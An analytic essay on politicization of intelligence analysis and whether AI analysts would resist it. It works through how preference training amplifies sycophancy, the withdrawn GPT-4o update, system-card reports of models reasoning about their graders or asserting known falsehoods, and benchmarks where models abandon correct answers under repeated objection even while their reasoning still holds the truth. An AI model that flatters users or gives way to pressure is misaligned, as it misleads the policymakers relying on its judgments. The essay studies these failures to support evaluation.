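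Control over finished reports doesn't depend much on who drafted them. The CIA (2026) said that Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or revision of its 19 reports after an internal review led by Michael Ellis agreed with the president's advisory board. Ellis also presented the agency's plans for AI coworkers. The order would have worked just as well on 19 reports written by an AI, and with less public objection, because an AI has no former colleagues to defend its work in the press.

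Reviewers are another target for pressure, and there may soon be fewer of them. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint US and Australian report from the think tank that later hosted Ellis's speech, urged managers to insist on automating parts of the analytic process. It described the review of drafts as a stage with a lot of human redundancy, where managers could probably find efficiencies. Reviewers do tend to be hardest on unwelcome drafts, but any of them might also notice that "unlikely" became "roughly even chance" overnight and ask why. If one person signs off on work that five people used to review, an official needs to pressure only that person.

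A government could also put pressure on the AI's vendor. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* lists what AI companies gain from working with intelligence agencies: unusual data, steady funding for risky research, recruits, and an endorsement that impresses banks and hospitals. It presents these as benefits of partnership, but a government can withdraw all of them.

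Defense One reports that Anthropic refused in early 2026 to lift restrictions that barred the use of its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated Anthropic's products a "supply chain risk", and the president ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the move in court. The dispute was over how the government could use the tools, so it is not evidence that anyone has punished a company for a model's conclusions. It does show that a vendor can lose government business by refusing a demand, and that a vendor may refuse anyway.

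Even without making threats, an agency that renews agreeable systems and drops disagreeable ones will end up with agreeable ones. It can also change a model's system instructions or train it further. This may be the weakest point in the argument, because Pillar thinks open pressure on human analysts often fails because they resent it and defend themselves, and a model with new instructions has no earlier view to defend. The model is immune to intimidation, but people intimidate analysts to change what they write, and they can change what a model writes without intimidating it.

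Skiadas comes close to conceding this. Just after the remark about loyalty, he adds that policymakers' trust could grow if they feel in control of guiding the models to meet each requirement. He is probably right, but a system that leaders can steer has lost the independence that made it worth consulting.

### What goes when the human analyst goes

A human analyst under pressure can put a dissent on record, complain to an ombudsman, resign, or tell a congressional committee what happened. Agencies could give AI systems versions of some of these options.

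Recording dissent is the easiest practice to transfer to an AI analyst, and a machine might do it better. An agency could automatically store the AI's first draft, with its likelihood terms, before any manager sees it, then log each change and who asked for it. Softening a judgment would then leave a record, which it rarely does now. But the log wouldn't carry weight in an argument. The State Department's dissent on Iraq had a group of experts with a reputation behind it. A TechTarget article about chief executives says AI can't replace colleagues with "the insight and authority to disagree". A model may have the insight, but it has only the authority that people give it.

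US law also established an ombudsperson for analytic objectivity in the intelligence agencies. Zulauf, who held the post when writing, describes it in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* as a venue for deciding possible cases of politicization. Developers could fairly easily build an AI analyst that notifies the ombudsperson whenever an official asks for a different judgment without supplying new evidence. Agencies might not want one, because it will raise false alarms, and after the blackmail experiment nobody will be keen on software that acts against officials based on its own reading of their conduct. The conditions for sending a notice would have to be narrow and public, and a person would still have to investigate, question the official and make a finding that others accept.

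An AI analyst has almost no equivalent of resignation. A model can refuse a task, and some do, but it gives up nothing by refusing, and the agency can turn to another system within minutes. People pay attention when an official resigns because she has given up something to do it, takes her expertise with her and may talk. The nearest AI equivalent is Anthropic's refusal, which made news because it was expensive, but the people who ran the company made that decision.

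An AI analyst would be easier to examine than a human witness in some ways and harder in others. Graves points out that investigators can pause a model, copy it, probe its internals and test it at scale, whereas the inquiries into Iraq depended heavily on what people remembered and were willing to say. But investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions at the time and the documents it had searched, all of which the agency under investigation would hold. A model also couldn't describe a meeting it didn't attend, such as one where a deputy secretary told the staff to try again, and the threat of perjury would have no effect on it. Liberty Nation's *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI* ends on the same point: "Machines cannot be held accountable; humans can."

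The loss is easy to exaggerate, because most analysts under pressure do none of these things. Curlee printed the general's version, and the Energy Department went along with the nuclear judgment on Iraq. After two years of firings, analysts presumably use these means of dissent less than ever. In an agency where nobody dares to use the right to object, an automatic record of the first draft might be worth more than that right. But somebody outside the chain of command has to be able to read the record, and that person needs protection for the same reasons analysts do.

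### No motive to please, but perhaps a tendency

The immunity argument more or less shows that a model has no motive to please, but its five premises don't settle whether it has a tendency to please. A tendency can exist without a motive, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos light gives everyone a flattering weight.

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) note that language models might analyze data with less bias than human researchers because they have no careers to advance or pet theories to defend. But they also note that models learn from text that biased people wrote, and that developers who train models to satisfy users may teach them to produce the conclusions users seem to expect. A more capable model might even be worse, because it is better at picking up hints. Allen and Peterson's experiment, in which they changed only the framing of a data analysis,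 supports much of this worry.

They also cite a study in which 29 teams of researchers analyzed the same data to answer the same question. The teams had little career stake in the result, yet their estimates ran from an odds ratio of 0.89, a slight effect in one direction, to 2.93, nearly a tripling of the odds in the other. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread, which came from how each team set up the problem. Nobody knows the right answer, so some of the variation may be reasonable disagreement. Still, the study suggests that incentives are not the whole problem.

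Software can pass people's preferences back to them without having a motive. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, an early and fairly mild statement of the case for AI, expected it to help analysts with bias and groupthink by finding reports that contradicted the established view. It also anticipated tools that would learn each analyst's preferences and recommend reports similar to those the analyst had liked before. These recommendations would reinforce the bias that the first kind of tool was meant to correct.

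Most protections for human analysts work by reducing fear. Avril Haines, as Director of National Intelligence, promised not to retaliate against analysts who failed to tell her what she wanted to hear. That promise could reassure a frightened employee, but it would do nothing for a model that leans toward the user out of habit. In Prendergast's account of yes-men, the bias comes from being scored against somebody's opinion, and a model can be scored that way during training, long before any policymaker uses it. An intelligence office in the US Air Force has listed the resulting problem as an open research topic. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* asks how anyone could verify that a language model meets ICD 203's requirement of independence from political considerations, which can't be established just by noting that the model has no pension to lose.

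How much harm the tendency does is less clear. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) sees a real risk of AI giving leaders their own assumptions back with the authority of objective analysis. The best evidence against her view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The AI advice was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and offered more considerations on the side they already favored. On average it still moved them away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted. The advice evidently contained enough information to outweigh the flattery, although making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect.

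This finding is encouraging, and it should make us less confident that a sycophantic adviser always makes its user more stubborn. It may not carry over to the leader Rovner describes, who wants support more than advice. The finding is also about how far people moved from their first inclination, but an intelligence agency needs to know whether an AI analyst would move a policymaker further than the human analyst it replaces.

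### Asking Claude about Iran

In 2026, after the United States had joined Israel in attacking Iran, Alex de Waal of Tufts University tested what advice an AI would have given on the decision. He had been struck by a remark from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that leaders might come to rely on AI until they could not decide without it. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* gives his full prompt. He asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the National Security Advisor to the president, using only public material from February 26 or earlier. The memo was to outline the possible outcomes and risks, including Iranian retaliation, of joining an Israeli attack that began by killing Iran's Supreme Leader.

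Claude produced the memo in about four minutes. It estimated a 10 to 15 percent chance that the Iranian government would collapse quickly, a 40 to 50 percent chance of a prolonged regional war, a 35 to 45 percent chance of a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners, and almost no chance of a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, activate its proxies and strike American and Gulf facilities before the military situation became clear. It also warned that the two allies would disagree about targets, when to stop and what sort of government should follow. It urged the administration to weigh alternatives such as sabotage and sanctions first.

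A model that anyone can use will write a bleak assessment of a president's war, quickly and at almost no cost. If the president lacked such a memo, it was not because one was hard to get. De Waal says he doesn't know what advice the president received, and he leaves readers to decide whether an AI tool would be an improvement.

One exchange can't show much more than that. De Waal is a professor and gave no sign of wanting the attack to look like a good idea. His prompt mentioned risks twice, so an agreeable model and an honest one would both have listed risks. He checked that all the memo's sources dated from February 26 or earlier, but he sent the prompt after the attack had begun, and the model could have used later news from its training or a search without citing it. A confident forecast about the Strait of Hormuz could therefore come from good analysis or from hindsight. To test the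 effect of pressure, he would have had to send the request again with one more sentence, saying that the president had made up his mind and wanted the case for going ahead, and see whether the model still estimated a 10 to 15 percent chance of a rapid collapse.

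## How training on human preferences teaches a model to agree

Telling a model that the president has made up his mind may change the odds it gives on a question about Iran, even though this adds no evidence and shouldn't affect them. This can happen because of how developers turn a program that predicts text into one that answers questions. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person picks, and train the model to write more of the kind people prefer. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with the questioner, training can turn that preference into a strong tendency to agree.

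### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Preference training, which engineers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. The developer gives it a question, collects two answers and asks a rater to choose between them. The raters are often contractors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a September report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the crowd workers the company finds through data-work platforms.

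People can't rate every answer a model will ever write, so the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the developer adjusts it until the scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88 percent.

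The developer then trains the original model toward answers that score well. Chasing the score alone could push the model into strange text that happens to fool the reward model, so the developer also penalizes it for moving far from where it started. If training reaches its ideal end point, the result for any two answers is

new odds = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

The odds are how often the model gives A divided by how often it gives B. exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a small β lets training change the model a lot.

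Suppose a question contains a mistaken belief. Answer A goes along with the mistake and answer B corrects it. Raters pick A 55 percent of the time, perhaps because it sounds friendlier, which gives a reward gap of about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that wrongly agreed 20 percent of the time before training, at odds of 1 to 4, would wrongly agree about 65 percent of the time afterwards, at odds of about 1.9 to 1.

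The raters in this example were close to indifferent. If 55 percent of them had preferred the correction instead, the same training would have cut wrong agreement from 20 percent to about 3 percent. The result also depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, β. If β had been doubled to 0.2, wrong agreement would have risen only to about 41 percent.

The example is much simpler than real training, where the model chooses among countless possible answers, the reward model works from a limited number of ratings, and the process stops short of the ideal end point. Developers also reward other things, such as code that passes its tests. The factor of 7.4 does little harm where the starting model hardly ever made the mistake. A model that wrongly agreed once in a thousand times before training would still do so less than 1 percent of the time afterward. The danger is greatest where the starting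 model already gave both answers fairly often, as it probably would on an intelligence question with thin evidence.

### Early findings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) credits Ethan Perez and colleagues with introducing sycophancy in 2022 as a systematic bias that comes from training on human preferences. Perez's team included short biographies in its questions, such as one of a 38-year-old doctoral student at MIT, to test whether a model would change its answers to suit the person described.

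In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed human preference ratings that Anthropic had collected. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, and this held after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. Reward models showed a similar bias when the team tested them on 266 common misconceptions, often scoring a convincingly written endorsement of the misconception above an accurate reply.

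On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it four days later because the model had become too flattering. Users reported that it praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former US government technologists, explains the cause using OpenAI's own accounts. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press, and this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

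OpenAI's published guidelines already said its models should not be sycophantic, but the company had no test for whether the new version complied. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. The bias could therefore do damage both in training and when the company took users' approval as a sign that the model was ready. As Georgetown Law points out, OpenAI has released no technical details of its fix, so outsiders largely have to trust its explanation.

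### When ratings reward agreement

The GPT-4o episode shows that a bad reward can make a model more agreeable, but not that preference training always does. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a model agree more or less with false beliefs. In the notation above, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. The exponential magnifies differences in score, so when β is small the outcome depends mainly on the few answers that score best.

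Harder training can increase wrong agreement even when raters usually prefer the correction. Suppose that half of the agreeing answers from the model that wrongly agrees 20 percent of the time are crude flattery, which beats a correction in only 5 percent of comparisons. The other half are tactful and plausible, such as an analysis that shifts from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" and gives respectable reasons, and these beat a correction in 55 percent. Overall, raters prefer the correction 70 percent of the time. Fairly gentle training, with β at 1, cuts wrong agreement to about 14 percent. Hard training, with β at 0.1, raises it to about 48 percent, because it gets rid of the crude flattery but makes plausible agreement much more common.

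Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favor agreement. They took general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the error and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more answers, the selected answer endorsed the error more often on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

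So the reward models favored the truth on most of the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in how researchers test language models, also interprets the result as evidence that the direction of the change depends on bias in the ratings. The figure of 30 to 40 percent comes from trivia with known answers and may not apply to intelligence work. It could well be higher there, since a rater who can't look up the right answer has to rely more on how an answer sounds.

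A more pessimistic paper, *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a rater who can only say which of two answers is better can't record that the preferred answer was merely more agreeable. This is true of collecting more ratings of the same kind. If 55 percent of raters prefer the wrong answer, a million more ratings will only give a more precise estimate of that figure. But better-informed raters might choose differently, and a developer can also correct the scores afterwards.

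To correct this, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. In the first example, it would take 0.20 points off answer A, and the trained model would wrongly agree 20 percent of the time, as it did before training. They prove that the penalty changes the rest of the training as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. To apply the penalty, someone has to know during training that the user is wrong, and a program has to detect agreement even when the user has only implied a view. Both would be difficult with questions about a foreign ruler's intentions.

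Preference ratings may also get too much of the blame for models' tendency to agree. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows a test from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks an expert how it tasted. People trying to be both truthful and kind tend to choose an answer like "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a speaker gives to informing the listener and how much to pleasing her.

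They followed these weights through preference training in eight combinations of two small open models, two sets of ratings and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the ratings or the method. However, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so some of their apparent influence may come from earlier preference training. Either way, a government buying a model can't tell how agreeable it is from a description of the vendor's ratings, and would have to test the finished product.

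### The rater and the boss

Raters put a language model in much the same position as the analyst in Prendergast's model, whose boss scores him against her own opinion. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer a wrong answer that agrees with the user. The answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake and so think the answer is correct.

If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way, and the GPT-4o update went wrong as the conjecture would predict. An intelligence agency could easily repeat the mistake, without anyone intending to slant the reports, if it let policymakers rate the reports they receive from an AI analyst and then used those ratings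 to improve it.

Models in training sometimes write about the person or program that will score them. Anthropic used an automated rater to search training transcripts for reasoning about a grader that the task had not mentioned. In long coding tasks, most transcripts contained such reasoning at the start of this phase of training. In tasks meant to teach honesty and good conduct, about 5 percent did by the end. Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases led to cheating. Still, a model reasoning this way is uncomfortably similar to an analyst who has heard a rumor about what number the general has in mind.

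A model differs from a human analyst in when it is rewarded. An analyst who expects a reliable count next month has a reason to be honest today, because his reward is still to come. A model was rewarded during training, and a later count can't change what it learned unless the developer trains it again. The pressure to be accurate therefore has to come during training, from questions whose answers somebody can check. Developers have plenty of these in mathematics and programming, but far fewer about the plans of the Revolutionary Guards.

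The rewards also came from strangers. A CIA analyst learns what this president wants, while a model learns from average raters to favor whatever view the person asking seems to hold. Shapira and colleagues note that the bias need not favor either side of a dispute, because ratings can reward agreement with people on both. Other researchers have found models siding with either party to a moral conflict depending on whose account they received, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*

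Politicization usually shifts a whole intelligence service's analysis toward the leader's views. An agreeable model could instead shift its analysis toward the views of whoever is using it. A defense secretary who favors a strike and a secretary of state who opposes one might question the same system before a meeting and each get analysis that supports their position. That would make the meeting less useful, but it would be easier to detect than politicization by human analysts, because the two could compare their answers.

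The other big difference is that a model is easier to change than an agency's analysts. OpenAI undid its mistake in four days by restoring an earlier version, which an agency can't do with analysts who have spent ten years learning what gets people promoted. But this would also make it easier for a government to train its models toward answers it liked.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. Training against agreement may tend to overcorrect, which could explain the increase.

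The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed standing instructions to assert something it knew to be false, provided it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. Following such instructions is different from agreeing with a user, but an agency writes the standing instructions for its own AI analysts, and a model's judgment of what is harmless may not be the right safeguard for a threat assessment.

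Much of this evidence comes from an automated audit. For each model, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model invents a situation and tries to draw out bad behavior, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dozen qualities. The company warns that the scores depend on which situations it chose, so they are often hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. It also lists weak spots in the audit, including very long conversations, in which a model may give in only after many turns.

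OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has chapters on hallucinations and alignment, with sections on deceiving users about code and about a broken search tool. No section heading in those chapters mentions sycophancy, though the tests may touch on it elsewhere. An agency might learn from documents like these that one Claude model is less sycophantic than the last, but not how often either would adjust a likelihood estimate to please a minister, or whether an OpenAI model would do so less often.

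### The dispute over measurement

Even with fuller reporting, the numbers would be hard to compare, because researchers don't agree on what to measure. Batzner and colleagues reviewed the field and found five main methods.

- Biographies. The tester describes the user and sees whether the answers move toward what such a person might believe. This can confuse sycophancy with personalization, such as using simpler words for a beginner.
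- Challenges. The tester replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and counts how often the model abandons it. The method is simple and resembles real conversation, but a model that changes its answer may just be unreliable.
- Misleading words. The tester plants wrong terms in the question. Real users seldom write questions like that.
- Misleading captions. The tester shows the model a picture along with a false statement about it. A model that agrees may have misread the picture.
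- Another model as judge. This is cheap and works on a large scale, but the judge has biases of its own.

Anthropic's audit uses the last of these methods, with Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, as the judge. If both models fail to notice some subtle kind of agreement, the audit will miss it.

Batzner and colleagues make the more basic complaint that sycophancy ordinarily means flattery meant to win approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed flattering. They want researchers either to find out how people perceive these answers or to use a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias".

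The complaint seems fair for chatbots in general, but it is weaker for intelligence work. A policymaker who gets the answer she hoped for is unlikely to notice anything wrong with it. Changing a judgment from "unlikely" to "likely" on the same evidence is a fault whether or not anyone feels flattered. Human judgment is still needed to decide whether the evidence was the same. When a user says she has followed the Iranian nuclear program for twenty years and thinks the draft is wrong, her opinion is evidence that a sensible analyst would give some weight. An experienced analyst could judge how much weight is too much, which an automatic count of changed answers can't do.

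Li and colleagues argue that existing tests also concentrate on the more obvious signs of sycophancy, such as open agreement, reversals and factual errors. They distinguish between agreeing directly with a claim, building on a flawed premise, misleading through praise or hedging, and changing position from one turn to the next. In intelligence, building on a flawed premise is probably the bigger risk. If an AI analyst had answered the White House's question about Tren de Aragua by taking the invasion for granted and discussing who had ordered it, it would not have agreed with anyone or reversed itself. A test that counted agreements and reversals would therefore have given it a perfect score.

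*EvalSafetyGap* recommends asking each question with the user on opposite sides, including questions with known answers, and varying the order in which material appears. It also recommends separate scores for agreement, correctness and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Separate scores would show if a model had become less agreeable only by contradicting everyone, which would look like progress on a test of agreement alone.

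## What happens when the person asking keeps objecting

A policymaker who dislikes an answer can keep objecting to it. Human analysts have always faced such objections, and a language model gets one whenever somebody types "Are you sure?"

### Three analysts and their superiors

Curlee's classic case of direct manipulation is from 1967, when General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam to show progress. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst whose memo had gone into the "indefinite hold" folder, objected but lost. A few months later, the scale of the Tet Offensive showed that the enemy was stronger than the official figures had indicated.

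In Baghdad in 2005, Curlee herself gave in within seconds when a four-star general deleted her graph of rising attacks without offering any reason to think that attacks were falling.

Michael Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, resisted pressure to change an assessment in 2025. The council's first assessment of Tren de Aragua, dated February 26, found that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. The president invoked the Alien Enemies Act on March 15 anyway, and the press soon reported that the agencies disagreed with him. On March 24 Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence (DNI) Tulsi Gabbard, asked Collins to "rethink" the assessment. According to CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Kent wanted a version reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the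 week. On April 3 Kent wrote to intelligence officials that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS".

Collins agreed to look again. The second memo, dated April 7, explained in more detail why the FBI partly disagreed. The bureau believed the detained migrants who said some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members, while most agencies thought those witnesses had reason to lie. The main judgment stayed the same. In May, Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy. Curlee writes that Gabbard had Collins walked out of the building.

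The government disputes this account. *Trump appointee pressed analyst to redo intelligence on Venezuelan gang* quotes Gabbard's spokeswoman, who called such requests "common practice" and the reported timeline "false and fabricated". An official who had seen the messages said that Kent only wanted a fuller discussion. Oddly, Kent was apparently happy with the second memo and pushed to declassify it, even though it hadn't given him the answer he wanted. Gabbard's office justified the dismissals as a way to end politicization, and another official denied that they had anything to do with Venezuela.

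Asking for a second look is normal, as CSIS points out, and Kent may have had new interviews with migrants in mind. But Barnes and colleagues report that the agencies had collected little new information since February. Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025) reports that Kent conceded in his first email that Venezuela might not have directed the gang. He still argued that a link was "common sense", because a hostile country would naturally want to send gang members across the border. An analyst should consider that argument, but it isn't evidence that Venezuela did so. The April 3 email is harder to defend because it gave a political reason for changing the text.

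### How researchers test for capitulation

Researchers test language models on a much simpler version of this. They object to a model's answer once or over many turns, without giving evidence. They count changes from right to wrong as capitulations, and count changes from wrong to right separately.

*FIGS* (2026) describes one such test from 2025, SycEval, which uses questions about mathematics and medicine. Its objections come in four strengths. The weakest only contradicts the model, the next adds a claim to expertise, the third adds a justification and the last adds an invented citation. SycEval reports the two kinds of change separately but also combines them into an overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* criticizes the overall rate because it counts justified corrections as sycophancy.

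The criticism is fair, although a model doesn't always deserve credit for changing a wrong answer to a right one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a second model writes the objections and makes up support for a wrong answer if the first model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The first model can therefore reach the right answer by luck, because it believed a study that doesn't exist.

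### One objection

Models from 2024 and early 2025 easily changed their answers when challenged. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested six of them, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented, and the tester then claimed to believe the opposite. The models went from right to wrong in 19.4 percent of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1 percent. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers. The paper's figures are inconsistent, because those changes should have cut accuracy by about 13 points and it reports a drop of 6.3. Accuracy probably did fall, but I would put little weight on the reported amount.

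*Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar imbalance on short factual questions. Challenges that offered no reason made models abandon correct answers, but neither challenging them nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

Newer models differ widely in how readily they give way to an objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They showed each model its own earlier answer, added a one-line objection and asked for a final verdict. To isolate the objection's effect, they ran the same exchange without it. On 240 short moral questions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25 percentage points more often when the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite view. The same objection barely affected Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict twice in 24,000 replies. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so these figures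 measure firmness rather than accuracy.

Some models gave in to a stated opinion, and others to a bare "I don't think your answer is right". GPT-5 mini moved 38 points in response to a stated opinion and 5 in response to the bare objection, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22. Across the models, results on one kind of objection were almost no help in predicting results on the other. Kent used both kinds, asking for a rethink and also stating what common sense required, so an agency would need to test for both.

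Objections had the most effect where a model was already undecided. Huang and Zhang first asked each moral question 21 times without pressure. Where the answers were fairly evenly split, the user's contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger than where all 21 agreed. On Sonnet 5's ten most evenly split questions, the effect was 92 points. Intelligence questions are often close, so a model's average score on easier questions may overstate how well it would resist pressure in intelligence work.

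Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or giving in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation after an objection, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any work. In one exchange it announced a careful recalculation but showed no work and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

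### Twenty-five turns

A determined official won't stop after one objection. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. Each of the 100 questions contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A model counted as having collapsed if it stated the false claim as a general truth.

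| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These rates include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which a model didn't give the right answer at the start. They are still very high, but the user had to bring a new argument each time, usually a fallacy, and fit it to the model's last reply. When the researchers used a fixed script of objections instead, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn five fell from 50 to 20 percent. Emotional appeals were the most effective, weakening the model's position in 44 percent of the turns that used them, compared with 20 to 26 percent for other tactics. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and also judged the replies, though a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

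The models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, this happened in half of the cases where Sonnet 5 gave in on these questions and in 83 percent of those where DeepSeek and Gemini did. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning called agreement a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Similarly, Curlee knew that attacks were rising when she printed the general's version.

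All four models held out better when the user pressed a stereotype than when the user pressed a factual mistake. By turn 25, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 20 percent of the stereotype questions and Sonnet 5 on 21 percent. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers train models to reject stereotypes but not to defend facts against a persistent user. If so, developers could probably improve this with training.

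Other tests have found much lower rates. On medical questions where the user offered no evidence, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 2 percent of single exchanges and 9 percent of longer ones. The rate clearly depends on the questions and on how the user argues, but in both studies sycophancy was more common in longer conversations.

### How far an objection should move a judgment

An objection should move a judgment only as far as it is evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is

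new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the objection if it is correct ÷ chance of hearing it if it is mistaken)

Suppose an AI analyst puts the chance that a neighboring state ordered an attack at 30 percent, and an official who knows the country well objects that it surely did. If officials like her say this 60 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, her objection doubles the odds and raises the probability to 46 percent. That justifies moving from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance". But if she would have said the same either way, perhaps because her minister had already announced it, the estimate should stay at 30 percent.

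When the person asking makes the same objection a fifth time, it adds almost no evidence, because someone who has objected four times will probably object again whether or not she is right. A model that treated all five objections as separate evidence, each doubling the odds that she is right, would raise that probability from about 30 percent to 93 percent.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and University College London, measured how far models depart from this rule. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded each model's confidence. They then told it that a second, fictitious model with a stated record of accuracy had chosen the other latitude, which let them calculate how much confidence the first model should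 have lost. Google's Gemma 3 12B lost about 2.6 times as much as it should have. When the second model agreed with it, its confidence changed by roughly the right amount.

In some trials, Gemma 3 was told that the adviser was right only half the time, which made the advice no better than a coin toss. With its first answer hidden, Gemma still switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was at least 77 percent. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, showing Gemma its first answer reduced how often it followed opposing advice from 85 percent of trials to 39 percent. Gemma 3 is an old model by now, and the adviser was presented as another machine rather than a superior. Still, the experiment shows how one model can both stick too closely to its first answer and give too much weight to criticism.

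Training a model to resist objections can also make it less willing to accept valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models either an objection without evidence or a reference note that supported the right answer. The unsupported objection overturned between 17 and 74 percent of right answers, depending on the model, while the note corrected between 54 and 64 percent of wrong ones. They then trained the models to resist unsupported objections. On a fact-checking test, this made Llama 3.1 8B 33 percentage points less likely to give in, but also about 50 points less likely to accept a correction backed by evidence. On another test the same model improved in both respects, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. An AI analyst with the first result would be more likely to resist a minister's unsupported objections,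 but less likely to revise its assessment when a new intercept contradicted it.

### Asking again until the answer comes

A policymaker can also get the answer he wants without arguing, by opening new conversations until the model gives it. If the model gives that answer 10 percent of the time, 20 independent attempts have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing it at least once. At 1 percent, 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance, and a simple program could make them. If a slightly leading question raises the rate from 10 to 30 percent, he needs only six attempts for the same 88 percent chance.

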